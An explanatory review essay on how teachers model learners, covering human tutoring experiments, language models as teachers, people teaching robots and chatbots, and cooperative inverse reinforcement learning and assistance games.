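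Brain scans also provide some evidence that teachers keep track of learners' beliefs. As Ham and colleagues note, Vélez and colleagues (2023) found that teachers use brain regions involved in social reasoning when they choose what to communicate, and that activity in these regions tracked the learner's beliefs. This fits the idea that teachers mentalize, but it does not show how they work out a learner's beliefs or whether they get them right.

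### Asking before telling

A teacher who doesn't know what a learner is thinking can ask, but questions take time. Osborn Popp and Gureckis (2020), in *Ask or Tell*, studied this trade-off by having 50 people guide a simulated student in building a tower from a red, a blue and a green block. The teachers could not see the student's blocks but knew the blocks were in one of two equally likely arrangements. They lost 1 point for each question or instruction, or 2 if the instruction was physically impossible. When they declared the tower finished, they gained 10 points if it was correct and lost 10 if it was not.

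The researchers treated this as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a planning problem in which the planner cannot see the current state and has to act on a belief about it. They compared people with a program that looked for the best action by simulating many continuations. They chose ten problems so that the program would start with a question in five and an instruction in the other five.

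A teacher can sometimes give useful instructions without knowing where the student is starting from. Suppose the red block has to be at the bottom of the tower and is currently on top of either the blue block or the green one. In both cases, the student has to start by moving the red block onto the table. All three blocks are then on the table and the teacher knows where they are, so asking first would waste a point. A question is worth asking when the two arrangements need different instructions.

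People began with a question on 83 per cent of rounds, the program on 50 per cent, and people earned less on all ten problems. Some may have disliked giving instructions before they knew what the student had in front of it, or considered questions a normal part of teaching. The experiment had no version without a student, so people might be just as keen to resolve uncertainty when they are not teaching anyone.

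Still, the teachers' questions depended on the kind of errors the student made. In a second experiment, 29 people taught a student who ignored one instruction in five. They kept asking questions throughout the round, since they could no longer be sure that the student had done as they said. Another 24 people taught a student who followed every instruction but answered one question in five incorrectly. They asked more questions at the start, and often followed one question with another. If two arrangements of the blocks are equally likely, one answer from this student raises the probability of the arrangement it supports to 0.8, and a second answer that agrees raises it to 0.94. But these teachers also asked questions when the screen had already shown them exactly where the blocks were, so the answers were of no use to them.

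In the experiment, the student's arrangement of blocks represents what a real student knows. An instruction to move a block has an obvious effect, whereas an explanation may change a person's beliefs in ways the teacher did not intend. The experiment therefore shows how people deal with uncertainty about what a learner currently knows, but not how well they predict what it will learn.

### Learning before teaching

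Teachers may find it easier to imagine what a learner will conclude if they have recently been in the learner's position. *To Teach Better, Learn First* (Stanciu, Lengyel and Fiser, 2019) tested this with 88 people. Each task showed a row of eight pictures sorted by some property, such as the vitamin content of foods, with a boundary between two neighbouring pictures. In the teaching task, people knew where the boundary was and had to convey it to a future participant by labelling only two pictures. The best choice is the two pictures on either side of the boundary.

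One group first played the learner in three similar tasks, choosing two pictures, finding out which side of the boundary each was on, and then guessing where the boundary was. A second group did the same, but with pictures chosen by someone in the first group. A third group went straight to teaching. In the first group, 17 of 29 participants made the best choice in all three teaching tasks, compared with 11 of 29 in the second and 7 of 30 in the third.

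The researchers measured teaching by how much it reduced the learner's uncertainty, in *bits*. One bit halves the number of possible answers. With seven possible boundaries, the best pair of pictures identifies the boundary and so provides log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits. If the boundary lies between the second and seventh pictures, labelling those two leaves five possibilities and provides only log₂ 7 − log₂ 5, or about 0.49 bits. People who had chosen their own pictures as learners provided 0.63 bits more than people who had not learned first, and those who had only watched provided 0.45 bits more. The two groups of learners did not differ significantly, so the experiment supports the claim that learning first improves teaching, but not that active learning improves it more than watching.

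It also does not show exactly why learning helped. The pictures and properties were different in each task, so people must have transferred something more general than facts about vitamins. They could have discovered which examples are informative to a learner. But practice with this kind of display could also have helped, because the third group had less of it and people generally taught better on their third attempt than on their first.

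Khan and colleagues suggested that people teaching a robot what "graspable" means started with examples far from the boundary to help it work out which feature mattered. That cannot be the whole reason people avoid the boundary, because the teachers here knew that learners would see the pictures already sorted by the relevant property. Even so, most of those who had not been learners first did not always label the two pictures at the boundary.

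Teachers often fail to foresee which hypotheses a learner will find plausible. Stanciu (2022), in *The Feasibility of Human Teaching by Sampling*, suggests that having been a learner could reduce this curse of knowledge by reminding teachers of the other hypotheses they once considered, though it might only help them imagine learners like themselves. In a second experiment, people learned categories of simple shapes over many trials and then taught them from what they had learned. Stanciu and Fiser (2024) report that active learners' examples left fewer possible category boundaries than the examples of people who had watched them learn. The advantage was small and appeared only with the categories harder to learn. Teachers in general chose examples too clear-cut to show precisely where the boundary was. Some caution makes sense, because a teacher who is unsure of the boundary may mislabel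 an example close to it.

### Language models as teachers

Programs also teach people now, and researchers can use the graph task to study how those programs choose what to teach. Harootonian and colleagues gave a text version of it to twelve language models, the newest from 2025. Each run of a model counted as one teacher. In the main experiment, these teachers saw the same 20 graphs as people had, along with their mirror images, and got no feedback.

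The researchers scored each choice by dividing its value, U, by the value of the best available link. In the first example above, revealing the link from D to G would score about 0.17, and revealing the link from E to G would score 1. Most models scored close to the Bayes-optimal teacher, and their scores didn't split into high and low groups as people's did. They also tended to do worse on the graphs that people did worse on, though GPT-3.5 and Llama 4 Maverick showed no clear sign of this.

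The Bayes-optimal teacher also best described most language models' choices. It did better than the reward heuristic and versions of the Bayesian teacher that made less use of the learner's route. One of these versions assumes only that the learner knows the links it used, and does not account for why the learner passed up better ones. The exceptions included o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose runs were divided among several strategies, as people were.

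The two marking exercises had less predictable effects on the models than on people. The models mostly marked the correct links when asked for those the learner probably didn't know, or those next to valuable circles. But marking unknown links did not reliably improve their teaching on the test graphs, and several models taught worse after an exercise, especially the one about valuable circles. Sometimes they taught worse even on the practice graphs, immediately after marking the links.

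One reason may be that most models already taught well and had little room to improve. Harootonian and colleagues also suggest that models, unlike people, do not experience mentalizing as an effort, so they have less to gain from an exercise that makes it easier. In addition, one of the two worked examples in each exercise shows a learner using a link that does not exist on that graph, which could have confused the models.

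The match with the Bayes-optimal teacher does not prove that the models infer what a learner knows, because, as Harootonian and colleagues point out, a model could have learned a complicated shortcut that turns routes and rewards into good choices without representing the learner's knowledge. They propose testing this with graphs designed to make shortcuts fail, or with learners that choose their routes in an unfamiliar way. For example, if a learner always took the first route it found instead of the best one, not using a better link would no longer show that the learner didn't know about it. A teacher that was reasoning about this learner would have to draw different conclusions from the same route.

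## Where teachers misjudge learners, human and machine

Toddlers point things out only to adults who don't already know about them, and preschoolers can spot and correct a learner's mistakes in a simple task. Yet adults often teach badly. *When teaching breaks down* (Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues, 2018) cites a study by Chi and colleagues (2004) in which college students tutored eighth-graders about the circulatory system for up to two hours. Although the tutors could ask questions whenever they liked, they tended to overestimate how much their pupils knew, and they sometimes missed misconceptions or failed to correct them.

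Aboody and colleagues considered two explanations for why teachers fail. When there are many things a teacher could say, adults may be unable to tell which would help. Or they may choose well, but for a learner who is considering fewer possibilities than the real learner is. The researchers designed a task of medium difficulty to find out which explanation is right. A two-hour conversation is too complicated to show this, and marking the corners of a rectangle is so easy that teachers hardly ever fail.

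### Five blocks and a machine

The machine in this task lights up when blocks B and E are both on top of it. Three other blocks, A, C and D, make no difference. The researchers told 20 people this rule and asked each of them to make between 3 and 20 examples for someone who knew nothing about how the machine worked. Each example showed some blocks on the machine and whether it lit up. The teachers made about eight examples on average. They rated their confidence that a learner would get the rule at an average of 6.05 on a 7-point scale, and nobody gave a rating below 5.

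Each teacher's examples went to ten learners, for a total of 200 learners. The learners predicted whether the machine would light up for each of the 31 possible combinations of blocks, and explained how it worked. Half made at most one mistake. The other half got 70.6 per cent right on average. Aboody and colleagues consider this a sign of partial learning because it is well above chance, but answering "off" every time would have scored 74 per cent, since the machine stays off for 23 of the 31 combinations.

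The learners' explanations are more informative. Of the 200, 104 stated the rule correctly. Another 42 understood that certain blocks turned the machine on but named the wrong ones. Another 45 had a different kind of idea, such as that the distance between the blocks mattered or that the blocks had to spell an English word, as B and E do. A teacher could have ruled out the spelling idea by showing that B, A and D, which spell "bad", leave the machine off, but someone who already knows the rule has little reason to think of it.

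### Good examples for a different learner

To find out what had gone wrong, Aboody and colleagues gave the teachers' examples to simulated pragmatic learners with different hypothesis spaces. The simplest learner's hypotheses were that the machine needed one particular block, two particular blocks together, or either of two blocks. It assigned the true rule a probability above 95 per cent when given the examples from 15 of the 20 teachers. Allowing rules with more blocks made no difference, as long as each rule used only "and" or only "or". Another learner's hypotheses also included rules that mixed the two, such as "B, and either C or E", so it had four times as many hypotheses as the simplest learner. It recovered the rule from only five teachers' examples. It never assigned a wrong rule a higher probability than the right one, but too many other rules still fitted the examples.

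Most of the teachers' examples worked for the simplest learner but stopped working when the learner had more possibilities in mind. This suggests that the teachers misjudged which hypotheses the learner was considering. If they had simply been bad at choosing examples, their examples should have failed with the simplest learner too.

Suppose a teacher shows that blocks B and E together turn the machine on, but neither does alone. The simplest learner is left with only the true rule. But nine rules that mix "and" with "or" across three blocks also fit, including "B, and either C or E" and "either A, or B and E together". A literal learner who initially considered these ten rules equally likely would give the true rule a probability of only one in ten.

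Suppose the teacher shows B and E together, then every block except E, and then every block except B. The machine lights up only the first time, which eliminates every other rule built from "and" and "or". This lesson also has just three examples, and it works equally well for the simplest learner. Aboody and colleagues conclude that the teachers' examples were excellent but too few. It might be more accurate to say that the teachers gave plenty of examples but chose many of them to rule out the wrong hypotheses.

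Learners could not make up for this by reasoning about why the teacher chose each example. When the researchers replaced these pragmatic learners with literal ones, the number of teachers whose examples passed the 95 per cent mark fell only from 15 to 13 for the simple hypothesis space and from five to two for the larger one. Such reasoning does not help much if the teacher never thought of the hypothesis the learner has in mind.

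The second experiment kept the original teachers' examples but changed what learners were considering. Before seeing those examples, 200 new learners saw how two other machines worked. One needed a single block out of three, and the other needed three out of six. These learners judged 92 per cent of the combinations correctly, up from about 85 per cent in the first experiment, and 75 per cent stated the rule correctly, up from 52 per cent. Only seven had the wrong kind of idea, down from 45.

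However, the number who named the wrong blocks fell only from 42 to 39. The other machines mostly ruled out ideas about spelling, distance and the like, which the simulated learners had never considered. They seem to have done less to reduce confusion between different combinations of blocks, the confusion that made the simulated learner with the larger hypothesis space fail. The machine that needed three blocks also hinted at the form of the answer by showing that a machine can need several blocks at once. The two experiments are therefore good evidence that learners considered more possibilities than their teachers had allowed for, but weaker evidence about which extra possibilities caused their mistakes.

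Unlike the simulated learners, real learners also probably don't start with a complete list of hypotheses. They think of new ones along the way, so an example may suggest a wrong idea as well as rule one out. The teachers never met their learners or saw their answers. They might have noticed the problem if they had, although Chi's tutors had two hours to notice it and still overestimated their pupils.

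### How knowing the answer gets in the way

Aboody and colleagues connect their results to the curse of knowledge, which can also affect how people judge decisions. In *Belief bias and representation in assessing the Bayesian rationality of others*, participants rated how reasonable a fictitious person's decision was after being told whether it was factually correct, which that person could not know. Their ratings were biased, even though a reasonable decision can still turn out wrong.

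The block experiment suggests one way the curse could affect teaching, but doesn't establish the exact mechanism. The teachers may never have thought of spelling, or they may have thought of it and assumed that a learner would drop the idea after an example or two. Aboody and colleagues propose giving teachers a list of hypotheses and asking how likely a learner is to consider each one. If teachers' ratings then matched what real learners consider, the problem would be that teachers don't think of the hypotheses on their own. If teachers still rated spelling as very unlikely, they would be misjudging what learners find plausible.

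Stanciu suggested that teachers may also infer what a beginner might think by remembering their own earlier ideas. If so, people who learned something recently should teach it better, an idea Aboody and colleagues connect with Hinds's (1999) work on how well experts predict novices' performance. The people who taught the block rule had no such memories, because the researchers had told them the answer at the start.

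Some of the teachers may not have been thinking about a learner at all. Showing the two blocks together and then each one separately is a natural way to demonstrate the rule, and it happens to suit the simplest learner. The simulations show only which learner the examples suited, so we can't be sure which learner the teachers imagined.

### Rewarding a robot for what it might do next

A person teaching a machine can misjudge its hypothesis space in the same way, and is also more likely to be wrong about its update rule. One of the first studies of this was the 2006 experiment with Sophie's Kitchen, the game in which a simulated robot learns to bake a cake. Thomaz and colleagues asked 18 people to train Sophie for as long as they thought necessary, and paid them $5 to $10 depending on how much of the cake the robot could then bake on its own.

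The instructions said that people could only give Sophie feedback, not tell her what to do. They could click on an object while sending a reward, to show Sophie that the reward was about that object. But her program ignored which object they clicked on and treated every reward the same way.

Many people used these clicks to give hints. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it sat on the shelf in front of Sophie. She could not have just done anything with an empty bowl or tray that deserved a reward, so the researchers took these rewards to mean "use this next". In interviews, many people said they had tried to direct Sophie's attention this way.

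Sophie's program could only apply a reward to what had already happened. Suppose she has just put the spoon back on the shelf, and the teacher gives the bowl a reward of 1 to suggest that she pick it up. The program moves its estimate for the last action 30 per cent of the way towards the reward plus its discounted estimate of future reward. If all its estimates are still zero, the estimate for putting the spoon back rises to 0.3, while the estimate for picking up the bowl stays at zero. The next time Sophie is in the same situation, she will put the spoon back.

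On average, 70 per cent of the feedback people gave Sophie was positive. Most people were already giving mostly positive feedback in the first quarter of the training, when she was still doing little right. Some said they believed she would learn better from positive feedback, as a child might. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that others may have given up on punishment because it seemed to have no effect. Sophie's program lowered an estimate and continued, without the reaction a person usually shows when told off.

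But the teachers also learned about Sophie. The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of the training, although the researchers had expected people to lose interest and give less feedback over time. People said they had come to realise that their feedback was helping, even when Sophie did not respond immediately. Many described her as learning in stages, with sudden large improvements. Such a program does look this way from the outside, because it explores almost at random and what it has learned tends to show only when it starts a new attempt. Many people also noticed, correctly, that clicking on objects "did not seem to be working", and stopped doing it.

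Seventeen of the 18 participants taught Sophie the task, so a wrong idea of how a program learns need not ruin the teaching, though it can make the teaching less efficient. Sophie's program would have benefited most from early rewards, but people gave more rewards later, once they were convinced that rewards worked. The participants rated their experience of machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, which is higher than one would expect of the general public. People with less experience might take longer to work out what the program was doing, or might fail to.

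In a follow-up, Thomaz and colleagues changed the robot so that it could use guidance about its next action as well as feedback on the last one. They report that this significantly improved several measures of its learning.

### Expecting a program to see what people see

Someone may understand when a program learns and still be wrong about what it has learned. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) showed people photographs and asked them to predict which of two labels ResNet-50, a program that classifies photographs, would choose for each. One photograph showed a barn with a weathervane, and the labels were "barn" and "flagpole". The program chose "flagpole", apparently because it relied more on the weathervane than on the building.

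Yang and colleagues suspected that people would work out what they themselves saw and assume that the program saw the same, which they call *belief projection*. Someone who always knew the right label and always projected would correctly predict all of the program's right answers and none of its wrong ones. The 76 people who received no explanation of the program came fairly close to this, correctly predicting 85 per cent of its right answers but only 33 per cent of its wrong ones.

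Projection is a sensible way to predict a good classifier's answers. If the program is right nine times in ten, a person who always knows the right label and expects the program to agree will predict its answers correctly nine times in ten. But in this experiment the program's wrong answers outnumbered its right ones two to one, so the same strategy would have predicted only a third of them correctly. Participants predicted about half correctly overall, the same as chance.

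Participants expected the program to be right more often when the categories were more familiar, which is further evidence for projection. The researchers measured familiarity by asking seven other people, for each pair of labels, whether they could tell the two categories apart. This expectation made participants better at predicting the program's right answers and worse at predicting its wrong ones. However, the researchers assumed that participants would usually know what each photograph showed and did not ask them, so some of the mistakes that participants seemed to predict may have been mistakes they made themselves.

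These people were predicting what a program trained by someone else would do, and were not asked to teach it. But if teachers also assume that a program sees things as they do, they will overlook its problems mainly where they find the material easy. A teacher who cannot imagine mistaking a barn for a flagpole will not think to show the program more barns with weathervanes. This resembles the curse of knowledge, but the teacher overestimates how similarly the program sees things as well as how much it knows.

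The researchers also tried to reduce projection by explaining the program to people. They used the teacher's rule of Shafto and colleagues to choose four labelled photographs, two from each category, that would lead a simulated viewer to the program's answer. They also showed people which parts of each picture mattered most to that answer. With both kinds of help, people predicted 55 per cent of the program's answers, up from 50 per cent. They caught 44 per cent of its mistakes, up from 33 per cent, but predicted 79 per cent of its right answers, down from 85 per cent.

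Much of this improvement may be due to general suspicion, since anyone who expects more mistakes will score better when two-thirds of the answers are wrong. Without help, people expected the program to be right for 85 per cent of its right answers and 67 per cent of its wrong ones, a difference of 18 percentage points. With help, the figures were 79 and 56 per cent, a difference of 23. The larger difference means that people became a little better at recognising when the program's answer would differ from their own, but they mostly just trusted it less.

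### A robot that only seems to learn

Watching Sophie helped its teachers correct some of their ideas about it, but a learner's behaviour can also mislead. In *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them* (Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues, 2014), 59 adults, most with little or no experience of robots, sat across a table from a full-size humanoid robot and showed it eight everyday actions. In some, such as hanging up a phone, only the final position mattered, while in others, such as cleaning a window with a sponge, the movement itself was important. The researchers told the participants that the robot would try to repeat what it saw. It did, but it was following a fixed procedure and learned nothing.

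The robot watched the demonstrations in one of three ways. With some people, it followed the object with its eyes or looked ahead to where the object would end up, as an attentive child might. With others, its gaze moved at random between places that mattered for the task, with timings based on children between one and two years old. With a third group, it stared at a fixed point.

People demonstrated actions more slowly to the attentive robot than to the staring one. Their first demonstrations of each action lasted 9.0 seconds on average, compared with 6.7, and they moved the object about a quarter more slowly. They gave these demonstrations before the robot had tried the action, so they could not have been reacting to its mistakes. The robot's gaze had no significant effect on how far people moved the object, how rounded their movements were or how often they paused.

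The robot that looked around at random got demonstrations lasting 8.9 seconds, almost the same as the attentive one, and the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the measures. So there is no good evidence that people were responding to signs that the robot understood. They may slow down for anything that looks around. Vollmer and colleagues suggest that the random gaze "opened a channel of communication", even though it did not show what the robot had grasped. Slower demonstrations might well help a learner that is trying to follow.

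The robot's attempts also affected the teaching. It copied the whole movement for half of the actions, and for the other half it moved the object straight to its final position. People could then repeat the demonstration as often as they liked. They showed an action 1.6 times on average when the robot copied their movement and 2.6 times when it went straight to the end. They tended to give more demonstrations in the second case even for actions like hanging up the phone, where going straight to the end was good enough. They seem to have treated a close copy as the best sign of understanding, whatever they were teaching.

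The extra demonstrations could not help, because the robot performed each action the same way however often it had seen it. In an earlier analysis, the researchers found that people also changed what they showed. If the robot's first attempt was partly right, they emphasised the important parts of the action the second time, and if it was wrong, they simplified the demonstration. These would be good ways to teach a learner that was making progress, and the teachers had reason to think the robot was, since the researchers had told them it would try to repeat their movements.

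### When a robot learns and when it seems to

Sophie's teachers often thought at first that their feedback was having no effect when it was. The people teaching the humanoid robot behaved as if their demonstrations were having an effect when they were not. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, propose a way to describe both mistakes. They classify robots by *coupling*, meaning how closely the robot's learning is tied to its interaction with the teacher:

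| Coupling | When the robot learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | A warehouse robot's human partner corrects its position, but its program stays the same |
| Singular | Once, after the lesson | A robot records a full set of demonstrations and learns from them when the teacher has finished |
| Iterative | At intervals during the lesson | A robot updates its program each time it gets down a hallway |
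| Step | Continuously | A robot updates its program at every moment of the lesson |

Some robots combine several of these. For example, a robot may adjust its grip continuously but update its map of the building only at the end of the day. Dallas and colleagues call this *hybrid coupling*.

A researcher places each robot on the scale twice, first by when its program actually changes and then by when the teacher would think it had changed. Dallas and colleagues date the perceived change from the first clear sign of learning in the robot's behaviour. A difference between the two placings is a form of *mental model mismatch*, the gap between how a teacher thinks a machine learns and how it does learn. The robot with the attentive gaze had no coupling but appeared to have step coupling. Sophie's program could change after every action, which is close to step coupling, but many of her teachers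 thought she learned in stages.

Dallas and colleagues trace such mismatches to what people expect of human learners. They draw on *constructivism*, a theory of education in which learners gradually build knowledge through experience. A teacher with this view expects the learner to learn from every attempt, including the failures, and to change during the lesson. Many robots instead store the experience as data and learn from it later, or do not learn from it at all.

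The researchers then tried the scale on published studies. They started with the 195 works in the reference list of a recent review of robots that learn from people, and kept 20 in which a person had influenced a robot's behaviour during some kind of learning interaction. In several studies of robots with no coupling, people responded to the robot by exaggerating their movements, changing their timing or altering their demonstrations. Dallas and colleagues point out that these adaptations only add to the teacher's work, because the robot stays the same.

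With singular coupling, teachers cannot see what the robot still needs during the lesson, and in some of the studies they gave it many similar or overly cautious demonstrations. A 2023 experiment by Hou and colleagues found that a robot's movements can affect how people teach it even when its learning does not change. In both versions of the experiment, the robot learned only after the lesson. In one version it also moved to a new position between demonstrations, and its teachers placed more importance on giving it varied examples. They may have thought it was already learning, but a robot that keeps moving also makes varied demonstrations seem more relevant.

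None of the 20 studies had a robot with pure step coupling. The closest were hybrids that learned continuously by themselves and received human feedback at certain moments. In one study, the robot either learned during the session and asked for particular examples, or collected all the demonstrations before learning. People gave fewer redundant demonstrations and found the work less demanding when it learned during the session. Dallas and colleagues conclude that the timing of human feedback matters more than the amount. But people could tell from the robot's requests what to show it, so the requests might have helped even if the robot had done all its learning afterwards.

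The review is better at showing how to use the scale than at showing how common mismatches are. Dallas and colleagues say it was not meant to be comprehensive or systematic. All 20 studies came from one reference list, and some levels of the scale have only three or four studies. More importantly, they inferred teachers' beliefs from how each study showed the robot's learning to its teachers, instead of measuring those beliefs. Two people watching the same robot could come to different conclusions about it, but this method would place them at the same point on the scale.

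### Correcting a chatbot

The same distinction applies to chatbots, and many more people correct chatbots than train robots. When a user points out a mistake, the correction becomes part of the text that the language model works from, so it can affect every later answer in that conversation. The model's weights, the numbers set in training, normally stay the same. Some chatbots also save notes for later conversations, and a company may use old conversations to train a new model months later. Otherwise, the correction is lost when the conversation ends.

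Users can't easily tell whether a chatbot has learned something lasting or only adapted for the current conversation. Suppose someone tells a chatbot how to spell a colleague's name, and it spells the name correctly for the rest of the afternoon. A human assistant who did this would probably remember the name the next day. A chatbot that has saved no notes may get it wrong in the next conversation, although nothing in its behaviour that afternoon would have suggested this. Among their 20 studies, Dallas and colleagues describe a similar case of a robot that adapted quickly while people were teaching it and also updated more slowly offline. To the teacher, the two processes looked like one continuous kind of learning.

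None of the experiments described here asked people what they expect a chatbot to remember, but overestimating or underestimating its memory would affect how they teach it. A user who thinks a correction is permanent has no reason to repeat it, and may not check whether the mistake has come back. If users think the chatbot forgets everything, they may not bother to correct it, or may give it an instruction meant for one task without realising that it will save the instruction and apply it to other tasks.

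## Machine learners that reason about why an example was chosen

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) criticise ordinary inverse reinforcement learning for assuming that the person being watched is only doing the task. In their example, someone makes coffee as efficiently as possible while a robot watches. This doesn't teach the robot much, because it never sees where the spare coffee is or what to do if somebody leaves the pot on the hotplate. They add that the robot shouldn't adopt the reward function it infers, because it would then try to get coffee for itself. It should try to get people what they want, which it can do better if they help it find out what that is.

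### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Their alternative, *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, is a game in which a human and a robot act in the same environment and see each other's actions. Many researchers now call it an *assistance game*. The reward at each step is R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, and the robot starts with a prior over the possible values of θ. Both players receive the same reward, so the robot does well only if the human does.

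The game's rules don't include teaching, but the human has a reason to teach because both players earn more when the robot is better informed. The robot has the same reason to learn.

In one example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. But a robot that interprets this choice literally would infer that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot infers that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore reduces the value of the human's items by 0.02 but increases the value of the robot's by 4.1.

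By the same calculation, making one of each is best whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this example to prove that an expert's normal behaviour is not always the best demonstration, even for a robot that expects normal expert behaviour.

They also ran simulations in which a program demonstrated how to move around a grid, and a literal robot then took over from a random position. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did better after demonstrations designed to inform it than after expert ones. In one case, the expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, while the informative demonstration visited both good areas. The robot also learned best when it assumed the demonstrator was good but imperfect. It can learn nothing from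 behaviour it assumes is random. If it assumes the behaviour is perfect, it may be unable to distinguish between the many reward functions that lead to the same path.

### A pragmatic robot in the kitchen

The robot in those simulations was still literal. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, designed a pragmatic one, which expects the human to choose actions partly for their effect on its beliefs. It updates those beliefs in two steps:

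P(a | θ) ∝ e^(β × Q(a, θ))

new belief in θ ∝ P(a | θ) × old belief in θ

Q(a, θ) is how well the pair can expect to do if the human wants θ and takes action a. The first line is the softmax rule and the second is Bayes' rule. Q depends on what the robot will do next, which depends on the robot's new belief, which depends on Q. This is circular, so the program works backwards from the end of the task, searching for values and beliefs that are consistent with each other.

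In their example, a cook wants soup, but the robot thinks the cook probably wants salad. Salad needs spinach, and soup mustn't contain any, so the cook waits instead of chopping spinach. As a simplified calculation, suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 for soup, the right dish is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and β is 2.5. Suppose also that the robot will make soup if the cook waits and salad if the cook chops spinach. For a cook who wants soup, waiting is then worth 1 and chopping spinach 0, so the cook waits with probability 0.924. For a cook who wants salad, the values are reversed, and the probability of waiting is 0.076. Multiplying these by the robot's starting probabilities gives weights of 0.2 × 0.924 = 0.185 for soup and 0.8 × 0.076 = 0.061 for salad, so the probability of soup rises to 0.75. The robot then makes soup, as the calculation assumed.

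A literal robot expects the cook to act as if the robot already knew the recipe. A cook who wanted salad could then just as well wait and let the robot chop the spinach, so the robot gives waiting a probability of 0.5. Its probability for soup rises only to 0.32, and it makes salad.

These numbers also allow a second, worse solution. If both players assume the robot will make salad whatever happens, the cook's choice makes no difference. Waiting is then equally likely under both recipes, so the robot's belief stays at 0.2 and making salad is its best choice. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that such games, like lessons taught with examples, can have more than one fixed point. They suggest that people usually settle on the most obvious convention, which a robot would have to share.

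In simulations with four recipes and a β of 5, the pragmatic robot and a cook who allowed for its beliefs made the right dish 97 per cent of the time. A literal robot and a cook who ignored its beliefs did so 46 per cent of the time. With a β of 1, which made the cook's choices much more random, the figures were 29 and 24 per cent. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) made such games faster to solve, and again found cooks who waited only to signal to the robot. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) found that, in simulation, a pragmatic learner with a pedagogic teacher mastered all its goals twice as fast as a literal learner with an ordinary teacher. But the simulated people behaved as the pragmatic robot expected, so the results show how much pragmatic reasoning helps if the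 robot's model of people is right.

### Learning from people's examples

One way to model teachers more realistically is to collect people's lessons. For *Pedagogical learning*, 39 people wrote examples to teach four text patterns, such as "five digits" or "anything in square brackets". Many paired an example that matched the pattern with a slightly altered one that didn't, such as "[dog]" and "dog". About 7 per cent of the labels were wrong.

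The study then compared a literal and a pragmatic learner on these lessons. For each pattern, both considered the right answer and two similar ones. The literal learner preferred short patterns that fitted the examples. The pragmatic learner also estimated how likely someone teaching each pattern would be to give this lesson, compared with the other lessons people had written. For example, "aaa" fits both "three or more a's" and "any number of a's, capital or small", but someone teaching the second would probably have included a capital. The pragmatic learner never did noticeably worse and sometimes did far better, giving the right answer a probability of 0.8 where the literal learner gave it 0.25. The test was easy, though, because there were only three possible answers and the pragmatic learner's model of teachers already included the lessons.

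Most machine learners don't choose from a short list of answers. They store many numbers and adjust them after each example to reduce their error, a method called gradient descent. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, adapted it for a learner whose teacher picks each example from a small batch:

new numbers = old numbers − η × g − 2βη² × (g − average g)

g is the gradient for the chosen example, the direction in which the learner's error on it grows fastest, and η is the step size. The average covers the whole batch, giving more weight to the examples the learner thinks a helpful teacher would choose. A literal learner stops after the first subtraction. The second moves the learner further in whatever direction sets the chosen example apart from the others, and β sets how strongly the learner expects a helpful choice. Suppose the learner has a single number,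 currently 0, with η = 0.1 and β = 5. If g is −4 and the average is −1, a literal learner moves to 0.4 and the pragmatic one to 0.7.

Yuan and colleagues proved that this learner makes at least as much progress as a literal one if β is large enough and the chosen example is more useful than the runner-up. In simulations, comparing the chosen example with just one of the others was enough to speed up learning.

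They also tested the learner with human teachers. Each person taught a literal and a pragmatic learner which tiles were good, bad or neutral on the same five-by-five map. At each step, the person saw what the learner currently believed and ten arrows showing the right move from different tiles, and picked the most helpful one. The pragmatic learner improved significantly more on all five maps, though it learned less from people than from the program it was designed to learn from. When a program picked arrows at random, being pragmatic didn't help, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the learner inferring too much from random choices. In other simulations, the teacher deliberately chose the least helpful example. A learner that was designed to expect this, using a negative β, still learned well, while a literal learner barely improved. A pragmatic learner therefore needs an accurate model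 of how its teacher chooses, even if the teacher is unhelpful.

### Assistance games in 2025 and 2026

For years, researchers solved assistance games only in small settings, with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft, where more than 10^400 houses were possible. Only the person could see the plan. Both gained a point for each correct change to the building and lost a point for each incorrect one.

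A standard reinforcement learning program, trained to help a person build a house, learned to do almost nothing, apparently because most of its early attempts lost points. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next action, and a search procedure uses those predictions to plan what the assistant does. The procedure is based on the one in AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess. With a simulated person, the assistant built 27 per cent of the house, and the person needed 158 actions instead of 200.

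Laidlaw and colleagues needed a model of the person to train the assistant, and compared eight. The two that maximised reward predicted real people's actions poorly and built much faster than people. Three that imitated recordings of people predicted actions well but built too slowly, because small errors added up. The other three combined imitation with planning, and came close to people in both actions and speed. Laidlaw and colleagues used one of these, so they didn't have to decide in advance whether people were literal or pedagogic. If the people in the recordings acted in ways that informed their helper, the assistant could learn to use that information. However, there were only 18 recordings, from five people.

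In tests with real players, the assistant reduced the number of actions they needed. Players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They particularly liked how it responded to corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player broke a block or two, it removed the other extra blocks itself. It went beyond the literal meaning of the correction, which was only that the player didn't want those particular blocks there.

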